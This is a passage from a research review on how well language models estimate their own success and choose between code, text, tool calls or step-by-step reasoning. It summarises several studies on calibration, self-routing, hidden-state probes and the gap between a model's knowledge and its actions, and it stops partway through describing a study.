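| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the attempt | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after it | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

These models are far more capable than the ones in the 2024 test, yet they were very overconfident, because the tasks were hard and their confidence hardly reflected the difficulty. Gemini's estimates of its chance of success before each attempt averaged 99%. Overconfidence on a fixed benchmark may fall with each generation, but people move on to harder tasks as models improve.

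The AUROC figures are too imprecise to rank the models or to show a trend. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so neither model is clearly better than chance. All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, but none of those differences is significant on its own.

Average confidence is a poor guide to discrimination, as estimates taken during the attempt show. A quarter of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 58%, which was 31 points too high. At three quarters, it was 17%, which was 10 points too low. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, as Claude became more doubtful about successful and failing attempts alike.

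This is also the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models, whose confidence grew as they worked. The prompts may explain the difference. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model review the work and look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work how confident it was. Changing the prompt can apparently matter as much as changing the model generation.

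Software may even be a favourable case for self-estimated confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared programming with long web research in three models and found that confidence during the task predicted the outcome better in programming. It attributes this to code changes persisting and making it hard for a model to change direction, so an early estimate is more likely to remain relevant.

### When the model has to choose

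The best evidence that newer models choose better comes from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), which tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 in a game with a simulated teammate. Each model first saw how the teammate did on a series of questions. It then answered each new question itself or passed it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. It never had to state its confidence. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, and so knew which ones it tended to get wrong.

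A model could do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. Ackerman then measured the partial correlation between a model's decisions and its own earlier results, which would be 1 if the model passed on exactly the questions it had got wrong. Newer models scored higher on all four question sets, and the trend was statistically significant on three. But no model scored above 0.3, and few had a clear result on all four sets.

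Some models also rarely let the teammate answer, even when the teammate had a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may explain a mediocre result for GPT-5, and suspects that training as an assistant makes models less likely to defer. Such a model might correctly predict that it will get a question wrong and still answer it.

In one study of a single generation of models, by contrast, larger models did not judge themselves better in mathematics or science. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen3 models of four sizes whether to solve a question themselves or hand it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions and is 1 for perfect decisions. On mathematics, the scores were 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51, from the smallest model (1.7 billion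 parameters) to the largest (14 billion). On science, they were between 0.42 and 0.46.

The two smallest models also attempted 722 Python problems and chose to solve every one themselves. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.41 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.36. Their choices were identical, so the larger model scored higher only because it could solve more of the problems.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct decision raised the mathematics scores to 0.80, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75. The smallest model with this training judged its own chances much better than the largest model without it. This effect of training may reconcile the two studies, because Ackerman's trend follows release date, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as in size. If companies have changed their training in ways that happen to improve these decisions, newer models would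 do better even though larger models of the same generation do not.

Neither game offered a choice between code and text. In the one test that did, Chen and colleagues' self-estimate prompt helped GPT-4o but lowered the score of the stronger o1-preview. So the claim that more capable models choose better between code and text has only indirect support, from a weak trend in a different kind of choice.

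### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they reply. This should in principle help them judge themselves, because working through part of a task can show where the model gets stuck. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in their first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole Python task before it stated its confidence. Those results may therefore not describe how the same models judge themselves in ordinary use.

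The third experiment left reasoning on for some models, because reasoning alone is not enough to repair a large program. These models were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and discriminated no better, although the team had expected them to do better. GPT-5.1 discriminated significantly better at the end of a task than at the start when it ran without reasoning, but not when it used a medium amount of reasoning.

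*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the length of reasoning more finely. It used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label their confidence in a finding as low, medium, high or very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess each statement's missing label, with a reasoning budget from zero to 24,576 tokens.

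With no reasoning, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Even with no reasoning, the model rated the findings as more certain than the scientists had, by 6%, and the gap grew to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second set, about whether substances cause cancer, the gap grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

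The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. The model was guessing how sure climate scientists were, not how likely it was to succeed at a task itself. With 300 statements, the early gain in accuracy could be chance. The reported rise in overconfidence happens within a few hundred tokens, which is very little for a model that can use more than 24,000. The experiment does show that more reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more cautious.

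Some evidence also favours reasoning. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the confidence of reasoning models followed the true chances much more closely than that of other models. Reasoning models also gave finer numbers, with 61.1% of their answers being multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for other models. Finer numbers would help in choosing between code and text, because two coarse scores often tie. But the test compared different models, so other differences in their training could explain the results. The test also let the models calculate the chances from memorised statistics.

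Even if longer reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates, it may improve only the estimate for text, because working through a task in words reveals little about whether a program would solve it.

### What there is left to gain

Higher capability also changes how much a bad choice costs. Let t be the success rate in text and c the success rate in code. The tasks that only code solves are all among those that text fails, so their share can't exceed 1 − t. Likewise, the share that only text solves can't exceed 1 − c. Nor can the two shares together exceed t + c, since one of the modes has to solve each task. So:

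Share of tasks that exactly one mode solves ≤ the smaller of t + c and 2 − t − c

If code and text each solve 5% of tasks, the choice between them can matter on at most 10% of tasks. If each solves half, the choice could matter on every task, and if each solves 95%, the limit is 10% again. So as a model improves on a given set of tasks, the number of tasks on which the choice matters can rise at first but eventually falls.

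In the 14-task test, the choice between code and text did not clearly matter less for more capable models. The average absolute gap between always using code and always using text was about 17 points for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The share of tasks that exactly one mode solves is at least as large as this gap. For o1-preview, the gap was 11 points on the five tasks it was tested on, compared with 18 for GPT-4o on the same five.

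On long multiplication, code was 62 points better than text for GPT-4o but could add only about two points for GPT-5 at its maximal reasoning setting, counting the first 15 digits of each product. A model that overestimates its arithmetic in text therefore now loses little accuracy on this task, whether or not its self-assessment has improved.

As models improve, it also becomes harder for any method of choosing between code and text to beat always using the same one. Suppose 2% of tasks can be solved only with code and 1% only with text. Perfect choices would beat always using code by one point. A model that sent all the text-only tasks to text, but also half of the code-only ones, would gain nothing. Cost soon matters more than accuracy. In the earlier example, code had to be more than four points likelier to succeed to justify its price, which is rarely possible when text almost never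 fails.

The choice between code and text still matters on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and there are always harder tasks to try. Models also tend to be most overconfident on tasks like these.

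## Self-chosen tool use and step-by-step reasoning against fixed policies

Researchers have tested newer models on two choices that resemble the one between code and text: whether to call a tool, such as a calculator or search engine, and whether to reason step by step before answering. In both cases, letting the model choose rarely gave more correct answers than the better fixed policy, but it sometimes gave nearly as many with fewer tool calls or less reasoning.

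### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues had seven models answer the same questions without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could use or ignore. Results from the first two conditions show whether a model should have used the tool in the third.

The study distinguishes three things. A model needs a tool if its answer without one falls below an acceptable standard. The tool's utility is the change in score from using it:

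Utility = score with the tool − score without it

Affordability is whether that gain justifies the resources the call uses. If a budget allows only K calls, it is best to use them on the K questions with the highest utility.

Tool use can have negative utility. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to describe "Sky Blue" without a tool, it described the colour and all its claims were correct. When it had to search the web first, the results were about football clubs, so it wrote mainly about Coventry City, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

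A model's need for a tool often doesn't match the tool's utility. GPT-OSS-120B needed help on 350 of the 500 questions in this task, but searching clearly improved its answer on only 154 of those. Searching made the answer clearly worse on 48 of the 150 questions where the model didn't need help.

### Web search

Each of the 500 questions asked for a paragraph about a person, place, product or other entity mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them online, and the score is the share of claims it judged correct. The last column of the table is an estimate of what each model would have scored if it had searched equally often but on questions picked at random.

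| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Hindsight oracle | Share searched when the model decides | Random searches at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 56% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 95% | 0.81 |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.70 |
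| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 92% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32% | 0.85 |

No model scored higher by deciding for itself when to search than by always searching. Three tied, but only because they searched on nearly every question. The best case for self-routing is GPT-OSS-120B, which got almost three quarters of the benefit of always searching with 30% of the searches. It also did clearly better than it would have by searching at random, so it could tell to some extent when searching would help.

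GPT-5.5 also searched on about a third of the questions and scored within a point of always searching. This looks like a similar saving, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching at all. Its searches therefore cost money and brought no measurable improvement on average, although the oracle's 0.94 suggests that better-placed ones could have helped. (The oracle overstates what any advance choice could achieve.)

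In a repeat of the experiment with a different search engine, Perplexity, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 79 of the 173 questions where searching improved the answer, and on 65 of the 327 where it didn't. So it was more than twice as likely to search when searching helped, but it still failed to search on over half of those questions.

Self-routing did better on a second set of 500 questions, taken directly from users' conversations. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 on them without searching, 0.45 when it always searched and 0.57 when it decided for itself. This was the only time in the study that self-routing beat both fixed policies by a sizeable margin. Searching hurt performance on average but helped on some questions, so neither fixed policy was good.

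Three people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 responses and mostly agreed with them, but the labels were so skewed toward one verdict that Wu and colleagues consider this only a limited check of the factuality scores.

### The calculator

The calculator tasks are closer to the choice between code and text, and their answers are easy to check. In one task, the models multiplied two to seven numbers of up to four digits each. In another, they squared a number of 4 to 40 digits. The third was GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers that Gao's team used for program-based reasoning.

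A program can contain the whole solution, including loops and intermediate variables, but a calculator only evaluates an expression that the model must first work out in words.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage solved when the model had no calculator, when it had to use one, and when it could choose, followed by how often it used the calculator when it could choose.

| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
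|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 / 64 / 65 (31%) | 90 / 100 / 100 (61%) | 11 / 100 / 99 (97%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 / 57 / 61 (63%) | 42 / 100 / 100 (97%) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 60 / 56 / 59 (56%) | 78 / 100 / 100 (100%) | 0 / 95 / 95 (100%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 18 / 2 / 2 (97%) | 17 / 0 / 0 (100%) | 0 / 0 / 0 (100%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 52 / 28 / 51 (5%) | 31 / 29 / 29 (11%) | 0 / 66 / 35 (56%) |
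| Gemma3-27B-IT | 59 / 55 / 56 (94%) | 42 / 100 / 100 (100%) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 / 75 / 73 (29%) | 99 / 100 / 100 (66%) | 81 / 100 / 100 (100%) |

On pure arithmetic, most of these models no longer avoid computation the way GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did under the 2024 self-estimate prompt, but that doesn't show that they can judge which problems they can solve unaided. Llama used the calculator for all 1,000 squares without getting one right, and Qwen3-30B-IT used it for every product, though it could solve 78% of them unaided. A trained habit of calling a calculator whenever one is available would explain both results.

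Mistral is the exception. With the calculator, it could solve 656 of the 1,000 squares, none of which it could solve alone. When it chose whether to use the calculator, it skipped it on 305 of those 656 and used it on 204 others. It missed nearly half of the squares it could have solved, though using the calculator every time could do no harm.

Requiring the calculator on the word problems lowered accuracy for six of the seven models and raised it by three points for the seventh, GPT-5.5. Llama gained 10 correct answers and lost 219. All seven did worse when they chose whether to use the calculator than under their better fixed policy, usually by only a point or two. The calculator improved GPT-OSS-120B's answer on about 4% of the problems, but the model called it on 31%.

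In the PAL experiments, by contrast, writing programs greatly improved Codex's accuracy on these problems. Newer models are better at arithmetic in words, so they have less to gain. The procedure may also have lowered their accuracy, since they had to decide whether to use the calculator and give it an expression before writing their final answer, and each reply was limited to 512 tokens. The calculator results are therefore weak evidence that code would also lower accuracy on such problems.

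Across the 42 combinations of model and task, self-routing beat the better fixed policy in 3, tied with it to two decimal places in 22 and did worse in 17. In 16 of the 22 ties, the model called the tool on at least 92% of questions, so it was practically following a fixed policy.

### Predicting need from hidden states

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without naming the tool. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need on the entity questions fairly well, but GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need. Asking the same model "Do you need help?" instead of "Do you know the answer?" could give noticeably different results. A model's answer about whether it needed help also didn't reliably predict whether it then called the tool.

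The team then tried to bypass these self-reports with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier trained on the six open models' internal activations just before they answered. One version, the latent need estimator, predicted whether the model would fail without the tool, and another predicted whether the tool would improve the answer. The team trained both on questions the model had already answered with and without the tool, then tested them on held-out questions.

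Predictions of need were more accurate than the models' own reports in most cases. Averaged over the six models, their AUROC was 0.70 on the entity questions, 0.60 on the users' questions and 0.73 on a set of short factual questions. The averages for predictions of utility were 0.61, 0.57 and 0.71. Adding a description of the tool didn't reliably help, which is understandable because a description of a search engine contains no information about what a particular search will return.

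Letting the need estimator decide whether to call the tool sometimes saved calls. On the entity questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored as well as it did when it always searched, while making only 72% as many searches. But the estimator beat the better fixed policy in only 2 of the 34 combinations where the team could train an estimator. On the users' questions, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50, because it chose to search for 68% of them and searching often made the answer worse.

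The estimator did better when the number of calls was limited. With calls allowed on 40% of the products, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 82% when the estimator chose which products got a call and 66% when the model chose. But the rule for self-chosen calls kept only the first ones the model made. Because Qwen3-30B-A3B called the calculator on nearly every product, the kept calls were close to a random selection, which would have scored about 65%. The estimator clearly ranked the products better than chance, but the comparison doesn't show how well the model could have ranked them if asked.

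Telling the models what calls cost did not keep them within a budget. For the entity questions, the prompt gave a price per call, a total budget of $10,000 and the number of calls made so far. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they overspent even when the prompt included the number of calls remaining. When they had to work out that number themselves, none controlled its spending.

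### Answering at once or reasoning first

Many recent models can either answer directly or write a chain of thought first. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple rule for choosing between them. The model first answers directly, and that answer gets a confidence score s. If s is at least a threshold τ, the direct answer stands; otherwise, the model starts again and reasons step by step.

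This differs from choosing between code and text in advance, because the model already has one answer when it decides. It also scores only one of the two options. That is less of a problem here than with code and text, because reasoning usually does at least as well as a direct answer, and its main drawback is the extra computation.

The study compared four confidence signals:

- Stated confidence is a probability from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer.
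- P(True), the measure Kadavath's team used in 2022, is the probability the model gives to its answer being correct.
- Perplexity measures how unlikely the words of the answer were, according to the model's own probabilities, so low perplexity means high confidence.
- Margin is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely predictions.

The team tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 questions from seven datasets, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science, law school admission tests and long stories. They chose each threshold on a random 10% of the questions and tested it on the rest, aiming to lose at most one percentage point compared with always reasoning. They repeated this 100 times with different splits.

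| Model and signal | Accuracy | Share of questions with reasoning | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, always reason | 79.9% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 79.1% | 68% | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence | 79.7% | 99% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, always reason | 83.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 82.8% | 74% | 171 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated confidence | 83.7% | 99% | 4 |
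| Qwen3-8B, always reason | 79.1% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 78.4% | 91% | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | 79.0% | 100% | 0 |

Stated confidence, the signal closest to the 2024 self-estimate prompt, saved practically nothing on any model. The better signals were informative. GPT-OSS-20B lost only 0.8 percentage points when it used margin to choose which 32% of questions to answer without reasoning, compared with the roughly eight points it would have lost by choosing them at random.

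GPT-OSS-20B reasoned on 32% fewer questions but saved only about 13% of the 483 tokens that reasoning added on average. This is probably because confident direct answers tend to be on easy questions, where the chain of thought would have been short. For example, one model was 99% sure that a Nike shoebox is too small for a swan, and skipping the reasoning saved 284 tokens.

All three models also reasoned on many questions they had already answered correctly. These made up 27% of questions for GPT-OSS-20B, 44% for Qwen3-32B and 51% for Qwen3-8B. In one case, a model was asked where you would put a glass after drinking from it. Its direct answer, the dishwasher, was correct, but P(True) was only 0.59, so the model reasoned through the question and reached the same answer.

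No signal worked best for every model. Margin and perplexity were best for GPT-OSS-20B, where P(True) often did worse than choosing at random which questions to reason on. P(True) was best for Qwen3-32B, where the thresholds for margin and perplexity led the model to reason on every question. No signal consistently beat random choice for Qwen3-8B. P(True) saved it 87 tokens, but with a standard deviation of 55 across the 100 splits, so the threshold depended heavily on which questions the team used to set it.

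The benefit also varied by task. On general knowledge, common-sense and story questions, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always reasoning while using 30 to 50% fewer tokens, if the threshold suited the dataset. On school mathematics, few tokens could be saved because direct answers were usually wrong.

### Low confidence and the benefit of reasoning

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) found the same limits in a newer test and helps explain them. It used four Qwen models released in 2026 and 8,359 multiple-choice decisions. It measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, averaged over different orderings of the options. The target, set before the runs, was for the rule to stay within 1.5 points of always reasoning while reasoning on at most half of the decisions.

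All four models met the accuracy target, but none met the savings target. Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.2% with direct answers, 82.7% when it always reasoned and 81.6% with the rule. Under the rule, it still reasoned on 62.4% of decisions and used 81% as many reasoning tokens as when it always reasoned.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to the difference between whether a direct answer is wrong and whether reasoning would fix it. The rule sent nearly all date comparisons and chess puzzles to reasoning because Qwen3.5-27B was unsure about both. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 35.5% to 99.0% on the date comparisons, but only from 40.4% to 45.8% on the chess puzzles. The same distinction exists in tool use between need and utility, and a confidence score for the direct answer measures only need.

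Before the model answered, the team also asked it whether the decision could be made at a glance. Its replies were better than its confidence at identifying the decisions where reasoning would help. For Qwen3.5-27B, they scored 0.491, compared with 0.436 for confidence, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the hindsight oracle scores 1. They were also better for two of the other three models and about equal for the smallest. However, for Qwen3.5-27B they were worse than confidence at predicting whether the direct answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.705 against 0.803.

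This is direct evidence that the signal with the higher AUROC within one mode can be worse for choosing between two modes. It also suggests asking a model whether a task needs a program, instead of how confident it is in text. But choosing by the at-a-glance question gave less than half of the possible improvement over random choice, and Ding and colleagues didn't test the question on code.

Asking in advance worked less well in an earlier study of older, smaller models. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% with reasoning and 19.2% without. When it chose by stated confidence, it skipped reasoning on 54.5% of the questions and scored 29.3%, slightly below the 32% expected from skipping the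 same number at random. When it was asked whether it needed to reason, it scored 38.9%, also slightly below the figure expected from random skipping, about 42%.

One version of the question had no effect on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, because their answer was always to keep reasoning. Signals from the models' internal activations and probabilities usually worked better than asking them, but Tan and colleagues picked the best thresholds after seeing the results, which makes those signals look more useful than they would be in practice.

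Telling a model to skip reasoning can save tokens only if the model then behaves differently, and with the largest model it didn't always save any. On competition mathematics, that model averaged 3,550 tokens when told to skip reasoning and 3,462 when allowed to reason, apparently because it often reasoned in the answer itself.

### Saving cost without raising accuracy

For both tool use and reasoning, the option that uses more resources is usually also more accurate. The table shows some of the better results from letting the model choose or using its confidence to choose. The last column shows the share of searches saved in the first row and the approximate share of reasoning tokens saved in the others.

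| Choice | Cheaper policy | More expensive policy | Chosen for each question | Hindsight oracle | Extra cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching about entities, GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 76% | 72% | 81% | 70% |
| Reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B with margin | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 85.0% | 13% |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-32B with P(True) | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 19% |
| Reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B with option probabilities | 62.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 85.8% | 19% |

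Ding and colleagues' counts show why accuracy is so hard to improve by choosing when to reason. Qwen3.5-27B got 1,971 decisions right only with reasoning and 260 right only without it. To beat always reasoning, a method would have to choose direct answers for the 260 at more than 7.6 times the rate it did for the 1,971. Even perfect choices would add only 3.1 percentage points, and reasoning probably failed on some of the 260 by chance, since the team sampled only one chain of thought for each decision.

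Code and text are more evenly matched, so choosing between them could improve accuracy more. For GPT-4o, text scored higher on nine of the 14 tasks in the 2024 test, and code on the other five. But choosing may save fewer tokens, because across the six models in that test, always using code was more accurate on average than always using text and used fewer tokens.

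## Why a correct self-assessment may not change what the model does

Self-routing can fail even when a model's estimate of its chances is right. The estimate must help predict which mode will succeed, and the model must have access to it when it chooses and act on it for the right tasks. Psychologists make a similar distinction between monitoring (assessing one's own thinking) and control (using that assessment to decide what to do next). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model may represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

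The gap can cancel out the benefit of perfect self-knowledge. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, only code solves 25% and only text solves 10%. Suppose a model always knows which mode will work, but acts on this for a share q of the tasks and answers the rest in text out of habit. Compared with always using code, it gains all the text-only tasks but loses the code-only tasks that it answers in text:

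Gain over always code = 0.10 − 0.25 × (1 − q)

The gain is positive only if q is above 0.6. A model that assessed itself perfectly but followed its assessment only half the time would score 2.5 points lower than one that always ran code without assessing itself.

### Needing a tool and calling it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with a search engine. Each model first answered every question ten times without the tool. If it failed at least once, the team counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. The model then answered each question once with the tool available.

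The mismatch in the table is the share of questions where the model skipped a necessary call or made an unnecessary one. The two call rates can be calculated from the published counts.

| Model and questions | Tool necessary | Called when necessary | Called when unnecessary | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.4% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
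| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 40.6% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 52.1% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 26.3% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual | 31.3% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 27.9% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | 27.2% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

Qwen3-8B overused the calculator, while both Llama models underused it. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often when it wasn't needed than when it was. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped more necessary tool calls than it made unnecessary ones, so a general tendency to call tools can't explain its overuse of the calculator.

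A model that never called the tool would choose wrongly only on questions where the tool was necessary, so the "tool necessary" column also gives the mismatch for never calling it. That mismatch is lower than the model's own in seven of the eight rows. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B chose wrongly on 41.7% of problems, while never using the calculator would have been the wrong choice on 14.4%.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. An unnecessary calculation does little harm, while skipping a necessary one may lead to a wrong answer, but the mismatch counts both equally. The definition of necessity is also strict. A model that solves a problem 93% of the time has about a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten runs and so being labelled as needing the calculator, though it can usually skip it without harm. The labels also show whether the model needs the tool, not whether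 the tool would help, and this difference matters more for search than for a calculator.

### Probes for need and for action

To find out where the mismatch arises, Cheng's team trained two kinds of hidden-state probe. Each probe takes the model's activations h at one layer and one position in the question, and computes a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

The team trained the need probe to predict whether the tool was necessary and the action probe to predict whether the model would call it. They tested both on the 30% of the data held out from training, using a correlation measure (MCC) that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 at many layers for most of the models, but on factual questions it did so at far fewer layers. The action probe scored above 0.4 across large parts of nearly every model.

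The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, so the team could measure the angle between the two probes. If a tool call reflected the model's sense of need, the two directions should roughly coincide, with a cosine similarity near 1. They partly coincided in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But in the late layers at the end of the question, just before the model starts its reply, they were almost at right angles. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine similarity at the last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

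The team then traced each question through two models, from the true label to the need probe's prediction to the action. Most errors occurred where the need probe was right and the model did the opposite. Many occurred when the probe's prediction was close to certain, so they weren't just borderline cases. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's need probe was wrong about 9% of the time, while the model's decisions about whether to call the tool were wrong about 42% of the time. This gap makes it attractive to let a probe trigger the call. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise when they need a tool, and that most of their failures come from not turning this into a call.

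### Does the probe show what the model believes?

This conclusion treats the need probe's output as the model's belief, which is questionable. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels. As the probe becomes more accurate, their method attributes more of the errors to a gap between belief and action, regardless of how the model uses the information the probe detects.

If a separate program accurately predicted need from the length of the sum alone, tracing errors through it would also put most of them after the "belief" stage, even though the length of a sum is not a belief. Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is easier to probe because its difficulty shows in the expression. They don't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question's text, so we can't tell how much the probe adds to such cues.

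The right angle between the probes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles, and quite different directions can predict the same label. The loss of the partial alignment found in the middle layers is more informative than the final alignment near zero.

There is better evidence for the action probe than for the need probe that the model uses what the probe found. Pushing activations along the action probe's direction reversed between 66% and 100% of mistaken choices in two of the models, depending on the model, the questions and the type of mistake. The paper acknowledges that the need probe has no equivalent test, because nothing in the output directly shows a belief about need.

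*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a related problem with probes for answers. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name, so a probe that detects the name hasn't necessarily found a decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes in six models predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, but the same objection applies to the word "know" in its title. These results do show that the activations contain information about need that the models' tool calls largely don't reflect.

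### Asking before acting

An experiment in the appendix to Cheng and colleagues' paper is closer to having a model route itself by stated confidence. They asked each model whether it needed a tool, to be answered yes or no without solving the problem, and then told it to answer the original question. The table shows how well the replies matched actual need (MCC), how often the model then acted against its reply, and how often its choice differed from the one it made without being asked about tools first.

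| Model and questions | Reply matched need (MCC) | Acted against its reply | Choice changed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 0.20 | 2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 0.23 | 4% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.07 | 5% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 0.23 | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 0.05 | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual | 0.19 | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | undefined | 0% | 27% |
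| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | −0.04 | 10% | 27% |

The models mostly did what they had said they would, but what they said had little to do with whether they needed the tool. Llama-3.1-8B said it would not search on any of the factual questions and then never did, so its answers matched its actions but were no help in deciding when to search. This is almost the reverse of the main result, where a probe measured the model's belief and the weak step looked like acting on it. When the model's own words are the measure, the estimate itself looks like the weak step.

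The consistency isn't surprising, because the model had just written its yes-or-no answer. But asking the question also changed up to half of the choices, so a test that asks for a self-assessment doesn't show how the model would have behaved without one.

A model may also have in effect chosen code or text before it writes its confidence scores, in which case the scores may rationalise the choice instead of guiding it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict a reasoning model's tool calls from its activations before the model replied, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Altering the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

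Not every model settles its decision before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, a probe predicted the decision barely better than the text alone did until near the end of the reasoning, when the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976. When the model didn't reason, the probe could read the decision from the start. If a model like this scored its own confidence partway through its reasoning, the score could still affect what it did.

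Agreement between a model's confidence score and its choice is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the score can track the choice without tracking correctness. In one result from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a confidence signal from Gemma 3 differed strongly between questions the model chose to answer and those it declined (an effect size of 0.351 on a scale from 0 to 1), but barely differed between questions it got right and those it got wrong (0.002).

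### One sentence of confidence or doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, directly tested whether words of confidence change what a model does. They ran nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of questions that take several steps to answer. For StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the models had a web search tool. For MuSiQue, which supplies the relevant passages, they had a tool that picks out the most useful one.

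Each model first answered without a tool, which showed whether it could solve the question alone. It then reasoned with the tool available. The researchers cut this reasoning off just before it ended, added one sentence, and let the model continue. The added sentence was either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and the text before it was identical in both cases.

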